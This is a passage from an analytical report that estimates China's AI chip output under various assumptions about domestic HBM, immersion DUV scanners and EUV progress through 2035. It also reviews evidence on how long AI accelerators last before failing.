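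Cambricon may be behind that schedule. Its revenue rose 108% in the first half of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* (2026). Output could still triple for the year if deliveries are concentrated in the second half. Revenue at Moore Threads, a smaller designer, grew 147% from a much lower base.

Adding Cambricon's target to Huawei's total would exaggerate what China can make, because both companies buy logic from the same SMIC lines and compete for the same scarce HBM, as do Biren, Baidu, Alibaba and several others. A better total counts these other designers by their share of the memory, which Epoch AI puts at a quarter of CXMT's HBM in 2026. If they got as much computing power from each gigabyte as Huawei does, that share would be enough for about 36,000 H100e, bringing the national total with Chinese HBM to roughly 155,000 H100e.

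For chips with any kind of memory, Epoch assumes that Huawei accounts for about 80% of Chinese AI computing power, so Huawei's 880,000 H100e would imply around 1.1 million for the whole country. Both national figures are rough, and the smaller one also depends on uncertain estimates of CXMT's production.

### From 120,000 to a million by 2028

Epoch expects Huawei to make about 1 million H100e a year by 2028 using only Chinese HBM. Most of the increase comes from CXMT making more HBM wafers. Chips finished in 2028 would use memory started between August 2027 and July 2028, when CXMT would average about 60,000 HBM wafers a month if its capacity grew evenly. That is six to eight times the 2026 average. Epoch lowers Huawei's share of CXMT's HBM to 65% because other chip designers will want more of it. With that share, Huawei would make 700,000 to 850,000 H100e if yields and chip design stayed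 the same. Reaching 1 million would require better yields.

If the other designers took the remaining 35% and used it equally well, China would produce nearly 1.5 million H100e in 2028 with its own HBM.

CXMT may not commit that many wafers, because HBM is currently a poor business for it. Wang and colleagues calculate that ordinary memory gives CXMT more than three times as many bits per wafer as HBM and a much higher margin. The prospectus for CXMT's July 2026 stock market listing does not mention HBM. Wang and colleagues still forecast the increase because they expect the Chinese government to push for it, so their figure of 100,000 wafers a month depends largely on a prediction about state policy.

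The state could also push harder than forecasters expect. Patel and colleagues think China could make tens of millions of HBM stacks a year with less than half of CXMT's wafers. At eight stacks per chip, 20 million would be enough for 2 million 910Cs after packaging losses. But when they wrote, CXMT had not installed the equipment needed to convert its ordinary memory lines to HBM, and they expected well-designed sanctions to slow that work.

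Forecasts of CXMT's total capacity for all types of memory have risen. In September 2025, Patel and colleagues expected the company to reach 490,000 wafers a month in 2030. Nine months later, Wang and colleagues expected it to reach 500,000 by the end of 2028.

### The optimistic case for 2030

Epoch AI also has a much rougher estimate for 2030 of 12 to 18 million H100e for Huawei. It assumes that China as a whole starts 2 million memory wafers a month by the end of that year and uses 30% of them for HBM. Those 600,000 wafers a month would be 18 times the level Epoch expects at the end of 2026. The estimate also assumes that Huawei makes only the Ascend 980, with 384 GB of memory per chip.

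The assumptions are generous. Some estimates put China's total memory capacity at 1.4 million wafers a month in 2030, which would reduce the range to about 8 to 13 million H100e if output scaled with capacity. Even Epoch's 2028 forecast requires output to almost triple each year from 2026. Reaching 12 million or more by 2030 would then require output to grow by a factor of 3.5 to 4.2 in each of the next two years, from a much larger base.

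Huawei updated its roadmap in September 2026, after Epoch had made these estimates. The new specification for the 980 would lower the 2030 range slightly, to about 11 to 16 million H100e. The chip will perform 28,000 trillion 4-bit operations a second, according to DonanımHaber's *Huawei’nin hedefinde Nvidia’nın çip imparatorluğu var* (2026), a Turkish report on the announcement, while Epoch had assumed 16,000 trillion. But H100e is calculated at 8-bit precision, at which Huawei promises 7,200 trillion. Epoch's assumption implies about 8,000 trillion if the 8-bit speed is half the 4-bit speed, as in the Ascend 950.

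Huawei also moved up the 960DT's launch by three quarters, to early 2027. Tom's Hardware reports that the chip will have twice the arithmetic speed of the 950DT and 288 GB of memory, compared with 96 GB for the 950DT in Epoch's 2026 model. Each gigabyte of HBM therefore supports a third less arithmetic in a 960DT than in a 950DT. The new chip should be better at decode and at training large models, but as long as memory limits production, an earlier launch would lower Huawei's total in H100e.

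Huawei may eventually ease the shortage with a memory design of its own. Sky News Arabia's *هواوي تكشف عن شريحة ذاكرة جديدة لمنافسة عمالقة الـ AI*, relaying a Bloomberg report, says that Huawei researchers will present a form of HBM with twice the density of data connections at a San Francisco conference in February 2027. Companies often present designs that are far from production, and the report could not establish how far along this one is. Denser connections raise bandwidth but do not increase the number of good memory dies on a CXMT wafer.

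### Foreign tools behind every estimate

None of these figures measures all-domestic output, because the fabs use many imported machines, including SMIC's scanners. According to Patel and colleagues, CXMT stockpiled years' worth of tools in 2024 and could still buy leading equipment from Japan for the vertical wiring in HBM. Huawei, which is building its own fabs, spent $7.3 billion on chipmaking equipment in 2024, making it the world's fourth-largest buyer. It has also created a toolmaker, SiCarrier, to copy foreign machines.

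The forecasts assume that this equipment keeps running and that Chinese fabs can keep adding more. If Epoch's estimates are right, Huawei's all-domestic production in 2026 is therefore below 120,000 H100e for chips with HBM, or below 500,000 if slow-memory chips are included. The size of the gap depends on how many of the machines in those fabs have working Chinese replacements, and the scanners are the hardest to replace.

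## How much is left if every chipmaking tool must be Chinese?

Almost nothing would be left today. SMIC prints Huawei's dies on ASML scanners, and *Breakthroughs or Boasts*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, attributes China's 7 nm chips to a stockpile of foreign machines. Until this summer, no Chinese company was making immersion DUV scanners in series.

On 27 July 2026, The Information's *China Begins Mass Production of Homegrown DUV Chip Tools* reported that a state-backed company in Shanghai had begun making deep-ultraviolet (DUV) chipmaking tools. A day later Reuters, citing one unnamed source, named the company as Shanghai Aishengna Electronic Technology Group. The Reuters story, published in The Straits Times as *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep-ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says*, repeats The Information's figures of about five machines in 2026 and roughly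 20 in 2027. The first buyers are SMIC, CXMT and the contract chipmaker Hua Hong. The source said the scanner needs further testing and is far from matching ASML's models. ASML shipped 131 immersion scanners in 2025, according to a news report on Euronext.

Aishengna dates from August 2023, has two state-owned shareholders and 7 billion yuan (about $1 billion) of registered capital, and doesn't have a website. It has absorbed engineers from two older firms. One is Yuliangsheng, a startup tied to Huawei's toolmaker SiCarrier, whose prototype SMIC has been testing since September 2025. The other is Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE), which the state has backed since 2002. Aishengna draws on both of the camps that the US policy journal American Affairs describes in Chinese toolmaking, one around Huawei and one made up of the traditional equipment firms.

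Reports since July conflict on how many scanners Aishengna has delivered. On 30 July, the DIGITIMES article *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026) reported that the company had already delivered its first five, which would complete the plan for the year. In September, Tom's Hardware's *Jensen Huang thinks China will develop its own advanced lithography chipmaking tools* mentioned only reports of a first machine. All About Industries relays Chinese media reports of six by the end of the year. Neither Aishengna nor the buyers have confirmed any of this, and none of these reports describes any chip sales. At a Shanghai trade fair in November, SMEE showed a model of a dry scanner, the older type that works without water.

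Earlier claims are a reason for caution. A shareholder of SMEE announced a 28 nm scanner in 2023 and then withdrew the statement. The press took a December 2025 government contract for a breakthrough, but it covered a dry machine for 110 nm features. The July reports are more credible because they name buyers and modest quantities, but they rest on about three anonymous sources.

The new scanners also use some critical parts from Japan, and late deliveries from suppliers have held down this year's output, according to ChinaTechNews's *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026). Chips printed on them would still qualify as all-domestic. But as long as the parts come from Japan, inspectors could use the Japanese suppliers' records to count the scanners, and Japan could stop the shipments.

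### What twenty scanners could print

In *The Lithography Loophole* (2026), Ryan Fedasiuk and Julia Torres of the American Enterprise Institute, a US think tank, calculate that an ASML scanner running all year at 275 wafers an hour would make 2.4 million passes. A wafer needs many passes before it is finished, so the number of wafers a fab can complete in a year is

$$W = \frac{S \times r \times h}{e},$$

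where $S$ is the number of scanners, $r$ is the passes each makes per hour, $h$ is its productive hours in a year and $e$ is the immersion passes one wafer needs. For a chip like the Ascend 950, which has two dies of about 400 mm² and counts as half an H100e, each wafer supplies

$$C = \frac{g}{2} \times p \times 0.5 \text{ H100e},$$

where $g$ is the number of good dies and $p$ is the packaging yield, here 80% as before.

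Nobody has published the speed of Aishengna's machine, so the table uses a quarter, a half and all of the 275 wafers an hour. For productive hours, the best case is 92%, the operating rate SMEE claims for its dry scanners in *China’s SMEE displays next-generation dry lithography platform at CIIE*, a report in the state newspaper Global Times. The other two cases assume 50% and 70%.

The number of immersion passes per wafer is less certain. Fedasiuk and Torres count more than 80 lithography steps in a 7 nm chip, with about a dozen critical layers that need two to four exposures each. If dry scanners did everything else, a wafer would need 24 to 48 immersion passes. Tom's Hardware's *Shanghai Aishengna named as the maker of China's first domestic immersion DUV* cites a count of about 19 multipatterning masks just for the layers up to the second level of wiring. That makes 24 passes look too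 low, so the best case uses 48. The worst case assumes all 80 steps use immersion scanners.

Die yield ranges from 20% to 57%, with the first section's 35% in between. The 20% is the lowest figure Fedasiuk and Torres give for SMIC's 5 nm process. The 57% follows from SemiAnalysis's estimate, cited by Tom's Hardware, that SMIC's 7 nm process has about 0.14 defects per square centimetre.

| Twenty scanners, one year | Poor | Middling | As good as ASML's |
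|---|---|---|---|
| Passes an hour | 70 | 140 | 275 |
| Productive hours | 4,380 | 6,130 | 8,060 |
| Immersion passes per wafer | 80 | 60 | 48 |
| Wafers | 77,000 | 286,000 | 923,000 |
| Good dies per wafer | 35 | 62 | 101 |
| H100e per wafer | 7 | 12 | 20 |
| H100e, logic only | 540,000 | 3.5 million | 18.6 million |
| H100e, if the same scanners also print the HBM | 250,000 | 940,000 | 2.8 million |

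The 18.6 million is not a forecast, since it would take more wafers than SMIC's estimated capacity of 720,000 at 7 nm and below this year. Fedasiuk and Torres run a similar calculation for the roughly 90 immersion scanners that Chinese firms bought from ASML in 2024, and get several million 7 nm wafers a year. Most of China's scanners make other chips, which explains much of the gap between these calculations and SMIC's capacity. Fabs also rarely run a machine at its rated speed around the clock. Excluding the incomplete dies at the wafer's edge would lower the figures in every column by roughly another fifth.

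The last row is more useful because Chinese scanners must also print the memory for an all-domestic accelerator. Epoch AI's figures for 2026 imply that, at current yields, one wafer of Chinese HBM holds enough memory for about three Ascend 950DTs, while a logic wafer in the middling case supplies 25. Each logic wafer therefore needs about eight memory wafers. There is no public count of immersion passes for CXMT's memory. Assuming 20 per wafer, memory takes almost three quarters of the scanners' time in the middling case and cuts output from 3.5 million H100e to about 940,000.

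Better HBM yields would recover part of that loss. Using slower, ordinary memory would too, because CXMT gets over three times as many bits of it per wafer, but the resulting chip would have the weaknesses in training and decode described earlier.

Even the worst case comes to 250,000 H100e a year, more than the 150,000 mark. Twenty scanners are few compared with ASML's output, but they would be enough if all of them made AI chips and could align their patterns well enough for 7 nm, neither of which is true today.

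### Alignment

The narrowest lines that a scanner can print side by side have a width of

$$R = k_1 \frac{\lambda}{NA},$$

where $\lambda$ is the wavelength of the light (193 nm for immersion DUV), $NA$ describes how wide a cone of light the lens collects, and $k_1$ is a process factor that cannot go below 0.25 in a single exposure. With the 1.35 aperture of ASML's immersion machines, the limit is about 36 nm. No improvement in Aishengna's lasers or motors will get past it, so 7 nm production on any immersion scanner depends on multipatterning.

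Each exposure must line up with the others, and the alignment error is called overlay. The Financial Times compared the Yuliangsheng prototype with ASML's NXT:1950i of 2008. That model's overlay was 2.5 nm, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's largest chipmaker testing first homegrown immersion DUV litho tool*. It could print lines 38 nm wide in one exposure, or about 19 nm wide with the pattern split over two. If each exposure is independently off by 2.5 nm, the combined error is about $\sqrt{2} \times 2.5 = 3.5$ nm for two exposures, almost a fifth of the line's width, and 5 nm for four.

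Fabs avoid part of this problem by depositing a thin film on the sides of the first set of lines and using it as the template for the next set, so that those lines align themselves. Fabs still need further exposures to cut the lines to length, and those can be misaligned. Chris Mack, co-founder of the semiconductor firm Fractilia, explains in Tom's Hardware's *China can make advanced chips without EUV, but the bill keeps growing* that designers can leave more space around each feature to tolerate the errors. The dies then get bigger, and each wafer yields fewer good ones.

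Aishengna has not disclosed an overlay figure for its scanner. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* reports that the scanner prints 28 nm-class features in one exposure and could reach 7 nm by multipatterning. ASML's NXT:1950i could in principle have done the same, but ASML developed later models for 7 nm. The NXT:1980Di, the first it sold as suitable for 7 nm, came out in 2015, and TSMC began commercial 7 nm production in 2018.

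A fab could still use a scanner with poor overlay for the less demanding layers and keep its ASML machines for the critical ones. This would increase the output of Chinese-made chips without adding any all-domestic ones.

### The rest of the production line

A scanner only exposes the wafer. Another machine, the coater track, spreads the light-sensitive resist beforehand and develops the pattern afterwards, and engineers have to match the two machines closely. The scanner also needs a laser and very precise lenses. Tom's Hardware's article on Aishengna covers each of these.

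| Needed for immersion lithography | Leading suppliers | Chinese substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Coater track | Tokyo Electron, 89% of the market in 2022 | Kingsemi, at 28 nm class and aiming for 14 nm |
| ArF resist | Four Japanese firms, 72.5% | Under 1% of the immersion type |
| Laser | Cymer, Gigaphoton and Coherent, over 80% | RSLaser, with a prototype for 90 nm and 65 nm-class machines |
| Projection lenses | Zeiss, ASML's only supplier | None known at this level |

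A chip made with imported resist would still count as all-domestic, but Japan could stop selling the resist. The chairman of Xuzhou B&C, a Chinese resist maker, estimates that China is five years from mass-producing its core advanced resists.

China is further along with other tools than with lithography. Its fabs bought 35% of their equipment from domestic makers in 2025, up from about 10% three years earlier, according to industry association figures cited by Tom's Hardware. The share passed 40% for etching and thin-film deposition and reached 25% for measurement tools. It was 18% for lithography, and most of those machines were for older chips and packaging. These are shares of purchases across all kinds of fabs, so they don't show how many 7 nm steps a Chinese machine can do. A fab that lacks a Chinese tool for even one step still needs a foreign supplier.

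Fabs adding capacity must now source at least half of the new equipment in China, which nearly guarantees Aishengna customers. Aishengna needs them because toolmakers improve a scanner by seeing how it fails on real wafers, and Chinese fabs have mostly refused to serve as test sites. SMEE built a prototype 90 nm scanner in 2011 but has never sold it steadily.

AI chips would also have to compete with other chips for the scanners. Of the first three buyers, only SMIC makes leading AI processors, and it prints phone chips on the same lines. CXMT expects to start production on about 350,000 memory wafers a month by the end of 2026. A shortage nearly doubled memory contract prices in the first quarter, so even a slow extra immersion scanner would be very valuable to CXMT. Most of the memory it prints will go into phones and servers.

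Replacing old machines may also take priority. The MATCH Act, a bill before the US Congress, would stop ASML from servicing the scanners it has already sold to the leading Chinese fabs. These scanners need specialised maintenance about every six months, according to the American Enterprise Institute. If the bill passed, many of Aishengna's machines might be used to replace them and maintain existing production.

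### Forecasts of different milestones

Published forecasts for Chinese lithography run from 2028 to 2038, but they don't all predict the same thing.

| Forecaster | Milestone | Date |
|---|---|---|
| UBS | High-volume production of immersion scanners | 2028–2031 |
| Tom's Hardware | Widespread use of the first scanners in fabs | Probably not before 2028–2029 |
| Dylan Patel, SemiAnalysis | Fully Chinese DUV machines | By 2030 |
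| Jensen Huang, Nvidia | Advanced Chinese lithography tools | By 2030 |
| AI Futures Project | 7 nm-capable Chinese immersion scanners in large-scale commercial use | 2032–2038, centred on 2035 |

The most detailed forecast is the AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*, published in June 2026, a month before the news about Aishengna. It makes two estimates by comparing SMEE with earlier DUV development. The first uses the 30 years the whole industry took to get from the first DUV research machine in 1988 to TSMC's 7 nm production in 2018. Adding 30 years to SMEE's start in 2002 gives 2032. The second uses the 27 years from ASML's first DUV product to the same TSMC milestone. Adding 27 years to 2011, the year of SMEE's first comparable product, gives 2038.

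The other method compares machines, and places Yuliangsheng's 2025 prototype roughly where ASML was in 2007. After that, ASML took eight years to build a scanner capable of 7 nm and eleven years until TSMC was using one commercially. At the same pace, China would get there between 2033 and 2036.

A Tom's Hardware headline cites 2038, the upper end of this forecast. The article gives the full range and the 2035 median.

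The AI Futures sample contains only one company, ASML. The 2032–2038 range comes from a few choices of starting date, so it doesn't show how likely those dates are. AI Futures Project presents its dates as a baseline to adjust. China could beat them because it knows which of ASML's approaches worked, has hired former ASML engineers and can take apart imported machines. Its state investment fund also has about $48 billion to spend in its current phase, with lithography a named target. China could also take longer, because its component suppliers are much less experienced than Zeiss was and SMIC is a weaker development partner than TSMC.

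UBS based its much earlier dates on patents. TNW's *UBS says China is unlikely to match ASML’s top tool this decade* reports that Chinese patents on light sources and lasers were about as mature as ASML's in 2004, the year ASML shipped its first immersion machine. Immersion scanners didn't produce 7 nm chips commercially until 14 years later. UBS and AI Futures could therefore both be right, since China may be producing immersion scanners in volume by 2030 and still need several more years to make good AI dies with them.

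AI Futures' forecast, barely a month old when the July news came out, already accounted for Yuliangsheng's plan for mass production in 2027. Its milestone is commercial 7 nm output, which five machines awaiting tests do not meet, although ChinaTechNews presents the news as an embarrassment for AI Futures. JP Morgan's analysts made a similar point after the news, noting that volume production depends on yield, overlay, throughput and reliability over thousands of wafers.

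ASML took two years to get from its 2007 position to shipping the NXT:1950i. If Aishengna really shipped a comparable machine in 2026, China took one year to do the same. The forecast's method would then add the six to nine years ASML took after that, giving 2032 to 2035, a year earlier than its original estimate.

The list of buyers may be the more important part of the news, because AI Futures regards Chinese chipmakers' willingness to run domestic scanners as one of the best signs of progress. It would now have three chipmakers to watch.

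All-domestic chips could also come later than Chinese scanners. AI Futures forecasts when those scanners will print 7 nm chips at scale, but the fabs using them could still rely on many foreign tracks and measurement tools. In an article that AI Futures cites, senior Chinese academics and executives propose that China complete an entirely Chinese 7 nm line and begin trial operation during the five-year plan that ends in 2030.

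Fedasiuk and Torres wrote before the July news and give no date for Chinese scanners. They argue that China doesn't need its own scanners yet, because the several hundred DUV machines it already owns will "almost certainly" print the 1.6 million logic dies Huawei wants this year. Morgan Stanley's forecast that China will supply 70% of its own AI chips by 2030, up from 42% in 2025, also covers chips made on ASML scanners. For a treaty that starts soon, those imported machines matter much more than Aishengna's.

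### The EUV prototype

In December 2025, Reuters reported that a state-run project had built a machine in a Shenzhen laboratory that generates extreme ultraviolet light. According to TrendForce's *China’s DUV Could Reach High-Volume Production in 2–5 Years* (2026), the machine took up nearly a whole factory floor and had not made a working chip. Its builders used parts from old ASML machines and other parts bought second-hand. Huawei coordinates the wider effort, which employs more than 3,000 researchers.

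EUV would remove much of the multipatterning. Tom's Hardware cites a comparison in which a 7 nm-class process needs about 10 multipatterning masks with EUV and 19 with DUV alone.

China's EUV light sources are still too weak. A team at Harbin Institute of Technology has reached about 100 watts, compared with roughly 600 in ASML's production machines, so each exposure would take about six times as long. Another team's source converts 3.42% of its laser energy into EUV light, but a commercial machine needs about 5.5%. The September article in Tom's Hardware expresses doubt that China is close to assembling even a prototype scanner. This may be partly a disagreement over what counts as a prototype, since a machine that produces EUV light but has never exposed a wafer is not yet a complete scanner.

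China's government wants its EUV machine to produce chips by 2028, but Reuters' sources thought 2030 more realistic. AI Futures compares the machine to the demonstration tools that ASML shipped between 2006 and 2008. TSMC began making 5 nm chips with EUV in 2020, 12 to 14 years later, and the same gap would have China doing so in 2037 to 2039. Counting from the start of China's EUV programme gives 2038 to 2044. UBS also expects no viable Chinese EUV machine within a decade. Even if the first chips appeared in 2030, China would have to reach volume production within five years for EUV to affect output by 2035. ASML took ten years to reach it from its first full prototype.

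### Three paths to 2035

The paths below estimate all-domestic output from these forecasts and the production sum. Each reaches 400,000 H100e a year on one of AI Futures' dates for large-scale production: 2032 for the high path, 2035 for the middle and 2038 for the low. Pilot production begins three years earlier, the same interval as between ASML's first 7 nm-capable scanner and TSMC's commercial use of one. First-year output is 50,000 H100e, which is what four scanners would produce at the poor rate if they printed both logic and HBM. Output then doubles every year.

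| Year | Low (H100e) | Middle (H100e) | High (H100e) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026–2028 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2029 | 0 | 0 | 50,000 |
| 2030 | 0 | 0 | 100,000 |
| 2031 | 0 | 0 | 200,000 |
| 2032 | 0 | 50,000 | 400,000 |
| 2033 | 0 | 100,000 | 800,000 |
| 2034 | 0 | 200,000 | 1.6 million |
| 2035 | 50,000 | 400,000 | 3.2 million |

Doubling is the least certain assumption apart from the starting dates. Epoch AI expects Huawei's output with Chinese HBM to almost triple each year until 2028, but that growth relies on foreign tools that already work. A new Chinese line would have to add scanners, make them faster and improve yields all at once.

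On the high path, making 3.2 million H100e in 2035 would take about 70 scanners at the middling rate. If Aishengna made 20 a year from 2027 and never expanded production, it would have delivered about 165 by the end of 2034. So even on this path, the number of scanners would limit output only if memory makers took most of them or the early ones could not be upgraded to 7 nm.

Chinese experts hope to start a trial line during the five-year plan, and the high path would begin a year before that plan ends. It requires Aishengna to solve the alignment problem almost as soon as its scanners are in regular use, and domestic tracks and lasers to be ready by then. This is possible, since outsiders have underestimated SMIC before, but everything would have to go right. The low path only requires Chinese lithography to keep progressing as slowly as it did under SMEE. The middle path is the best single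 guess, and it already allows for a delay of about two years from the experts' target.

EUV adds nothing to any of the three paths before 2036. The paths also leave out AI chips made on a 14 nm all-Chinese line, which the same experts want in stable production by 2030. These chips would have fewer transistors and use more power for the same work, but they can be made with less precise alignment and could arrive first.

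## How long do AI chips last?

A chip finished in 2029 counts towards a cluster in 2035 only if it still works then. Public estimates of an AI chip's lifespan range from one year to eight, partly because people use the word to mean three different things. A chip fails physically when it stops computing correctly and nobody can repair it. It becomes obsolete when newer chips do the same work so cheaply that running it loses money. It also depreciates in its owner's accounts, which spread the purchase price over a number of years that the owner chooses. Someone building a hidden stock can keep using an obsolete or fully depreciated chip, so only physical failure is certain to remove a chip from the stock.

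### Failures in large clusters

The best public data on failures come from training runs. A large run usually needs every chip to work at the same time, so one fault stops it and the operator records the cause. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) lists 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days on 16,384 H100 GPUs, which are Nvidia AI chips. It attributes 58.7% of the interruptions to the GPUs. That is about 246 GPU faults in 2,400 chip-years, or 10 a year for every 100 chips.

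Meta has since published figures for a larger job. Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, report 2.3 interruptions a day per 1,000 servers on about 32,000 GPUs. If each server holds eight GPUs, the yearly rate per chip is

$$\frac{2.3 \times 365}{1{,}000 \times 8} \approx 0.105.$$

In their list of causes, about 32% of the interruptions came from faults in the GPUs' memory, arithmetic units and cooling contacts, or 3 faults a year per 100 chips. Counting connection faults between the GPUs and the rest of the server could raise that to 5.

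The table adds two Meta research clusters, which *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (Kokolis, Kuchnik and colleagues, 2024) followed for 11 months. It also includes the training of the open language model BLOOM, which had one or two GPU failures a week according to the survey *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (2024).

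| System | All interruptions per 100 chips a year | GPU faults per 100 chips a year |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 run, 16,384 H100s | 17 | 10 |
| Later Meta job, about 32,000 GPUs | 10 | 3 |
| Meta research cluster, 16,000 A100s | 30 | not calculated |
| Meta research cluster, 8,000 A100s | 11 | not calculated |
| BLOOM run, 384 GPUs | not calculated | 14–27 |

The two research clusters use the same type of server, but servers in one failed almost three times as often per day of use. Its operators also replaced GPUs about three times as often. Kokolis and colleagues think heavier workloads may explain both differences. That cluster's monthly average failure rate also varied sevenfold over the period.

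### Most faults don't destroy a chip

All these figures overstate how many chips are lost for good. After many faults, an engineer resets the GPU or restarts the server and the chip works again. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) covers 855 days of errors on Delta, a University of Illinois system with 1,168 GPUs. A faulty control processor took one server down for 23 hours, until a restart fixed it. On average, Delta's GPU servers were available 99.5% of the time.

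One bad machine can also cause many interruptions. On Meta's 32,000-GPU job, engineers traced 37 interruptions caused by numerical errors to seven servers. According to the *BlueLM-2.5-3B Technical Report* (2025), machines that have failed once are more likely to fail again even after repair, so BlueLM's developers exclude them from large runs. A chip's useful life for large training runs can therefore end before it stops working entirely.

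None of these operators has published the share of faults that end with a scrapped chip. The closest figure is second-hand, from *ReviveMoE* (2026), which reports that IBM had hardware failure rates of 2–5% a month and that many of the failures needed repair by the vendor. If IBM was counting eight-GPU servers, with one GPU at fault each time, that would be 3 to 7.5 failures a year per 100 chips.

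Temporary faults still raise the number of chips needed, because the owner needs spares to cover for those under repair. Cui and colleagues estimate that large systems with Delta's availability would need 5–20% more capacity than the job requires. To keep 150,000 H100e running, an owner would therefore need 157,500 to 180,000. The extra chips are a one-time addition to the target rather than a yearly loss. *LLM360 K2* (2025) describes an open model trained on 60 servers, with four more in reserve and hardware trouble almost every week.

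### Titan's bad resistor

The best record of chip replacements comes from a much older machine, Titan, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States with 18,688 Nvidia K20X GPUs. For more than two years after it entered service in 2013, Titan lost about one GPU a week. The rate then rose sharply, and by July 2017 the laboratory had replaced 9,500 of the GPUs. *GPU Age-Aware Scheduling to Improve the Reliability of Leadership Jobs on Titan*, by Zimmer, Maxwell and colleagues, gives the failure counts used to calculate the last column.

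| GPUs | Failures | Yearly rate |
|---|---|---|
| All 18,688, first years | 1 a week | 0.3% |
| All 18,688, at the peak | 12 a day | 23% |
| 9,500 replacements | 1 a day | 4% |
| 9,188 remaining originals | 5 a day | 20% |

Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *GPU Lifetimes on Titan Supercomputer* attributes the failures to corrosion of a resistor on the circuit board. The processors were sound, but the laboratory had to replace the boards because it could not easily repair them.

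*GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, also relies on Titan but uses a much higher loss rate. It assumes that 30% of computing hardware is lost every year, based on Titan's GPUs lasting an average of 2.8 years before failing. At a steady 30% a year, Titan would have had about 15 failures a day, more than it had even at its worst. The 2.8-year average probably covers only the GPUs that failed, so 30% is too high as a general loss rate.

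Heat made the corrosion worse. GPUs at the top of a cabinet, furthest from the cold air, failed sooner and more often than those at the bottom. *SSH-Net* (2026), which fits a neural network to the same data, finds the same pattern. A covert owner who installed less cooling equipment to avoid attention might therefore lose chips faster.

### Huawei's chips

Nobody seems to have published a yearly failure rate for Ascend chips. *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference* (2026) describes an attempt to run two large models on 16 Ascend 910 cards. The chips' computing cores repeatedly reported low-level faults, and the engineers had to patch the software twelve times and build their own system to recover from failures. Both models eventually ran correctly. The paper describes the hardware as capable and attributes most of the difficulty to the platform's immaturity.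 It doesn't report how many cards, if any, failed permanently.

The Institute for Progress also calls Huawei's chips less reliable than American ones, but it attributes this to their software. Software problems waste computing time, so they belong in the utilisation term of the training formula, and treating them as lost chips too would count them twice.

The availability of new hardware can also improve quickly after deployment. *SIGMA* (2025) describes a cluster of about 1,700 to 2,100 accelerators that were still early in their product life. Their availability rose from 86.3% to 98.3% between March and August 2025 as the operators automated fault detection and isolation.

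Memory is a particular worry for all-domestic chips because Chinese manufacturers are only beginning to make HBM. Memory caused 155 of the 678 interruptions on Meta's 32,000-GPU job, more than any other single cause. On Delta, however, memory was more than 30 times as reliable as the rest of the GPU hardware. If Meta's experience is the better guide, Chinese accelerators could fail more often than Nvidia's. A bad memory stack usually means replacing the whole accelerator, since the stacks and logic dies are bonded into one package.

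### Three years or six?

The best-known dispute about chip lifespans is mainly about company profits. A company that spreads the cost of a $30,000 chip over three years records $10,000 a year. Over six years, it records only $5,000 a year and so reports higher profits in the early years. Amazon extended its servers' depreciation period from three years to four in 2020, according to SiliconANGLE's *Resetting GPU depreciation* (2025), which argues that GPUs stay useful for much longer than critics claim. The investor Michael Burry thinks the large technology companies now use periods that are too long, and estimates that they will understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028 (Fortune, 2025). The research firm Alpine Macro calls such fears overstated.

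According to SpaceDaily, Burry and Mihir Kshirsagar, a researcher at Princeton, put the realistic lifespan at two or three years. Nvidia defends four to six years, citing real-world use. The same article cites a 9% annual failure rate from a Meta study of Llama, which is close to the 10 GPU faults per 100 chips calculated above. If the two figures measure the same thing, the 9% counts faults, including repairable ones, and doesn't imply that 9% of the chips died.

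The argument that AI chips have short lives is mostly economic. Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* explains that a data centre with a fixed power supply earns more per kilowatt from newer chips. Once an old chip's electricity and cooling cost more than its output sells for, the chip is worth almost nothing, even if it still works perfectly.

Most evidence that AI chips last a long time comes from chips still in service. In a blog post, software engineer Sean Goedecke cites Google's statement that it has eight-year-old AI chips running at full utilisation. He also quotes the head of Amazon's cloud business, who said in February 2026 that the company had never retired a server with A100s, which Nvidia began making in 2020, but Amazon may have replaced individual GPUs inside those servers. An anonymous commenter whom Goedecke cites reported that a university cluster lost under 20% of its GPUs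 in six years, which is less than 4% a year.

Only one prominent claim that AI chips are short-lived is about physical wear. Anton Shilov of Tom's Hardware reported an unnamed Google architect's estimate that GPUs in data centres last one to three years, depending on how heavily they are used. This estimate is weak evidence because it comes from a single anonymous source, and it is hard to reconcile with the A100s still in service.

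### Four years at the frontier

Chips leave frontier training well before they wear out. Epoch AI measured how long each chip was used to train models that were among the ten largest when published, counting from the chip's release to the last such model's publication. For the five designs it could assess from Nvidia's V100 onward, the median was 3.9 years and the range was 2.3 to 4.5 years. The actual period of use is slightly shorter, because developers often publish a model weeks or months after training it. The Institute for Progress expects the period to shorten now that Nvidia releases a new generation about every year.

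The four years run from a design's release, so a chip bought two years after that would have had only about two years left at the frontier. These chips kept working after they left the frontier, and Epoch found at least one design still being used to train a notable, though smaller, model 6.5 years after release.

### What a treaty changes

Developers retire chips from frontier training because better ones arrive. If a treaty stopped the rest of the world from improving its AI chips, a chip made in 2029 could be nearly as competitive in 2035 as when it was new. Even without a treaty, the chip's H100e rating would not change, and neither would the time a given stock of chips needs for a training run. Obsolescence matters only when comparing that stock with rivals' clusters.

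A covert owner also has no customers to satisfy and cares little about the electricity bill, so it can keep running chips that a cloud company would scrap. But if it can hide only a limited amount of power and has newer chips that do more work per watt, it may retire working chips to free up power for the newer ones.

Repairs would be harder, however. When Titan's GPUs began to fail, Nvidia had already stopped making the K20X, so the laboratory could not replace all of them. Huawei plans a new Ascend generation roughly every year, so a secret programme could also run out of spares for its older chips. It could take parts from dead boards or use new chips as replacements, but those new chips would then not increase its stock. Sending broken machines to an outside vendor might also reveal that they exist.

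### Loss rates for the accumulation sums

The estimates of how fast a stock could build up use three constant loss rates, all for physical failure alone.

| Case | Lost each year | Still working after 5 years | Still working after 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 3% | 86% | 74% |
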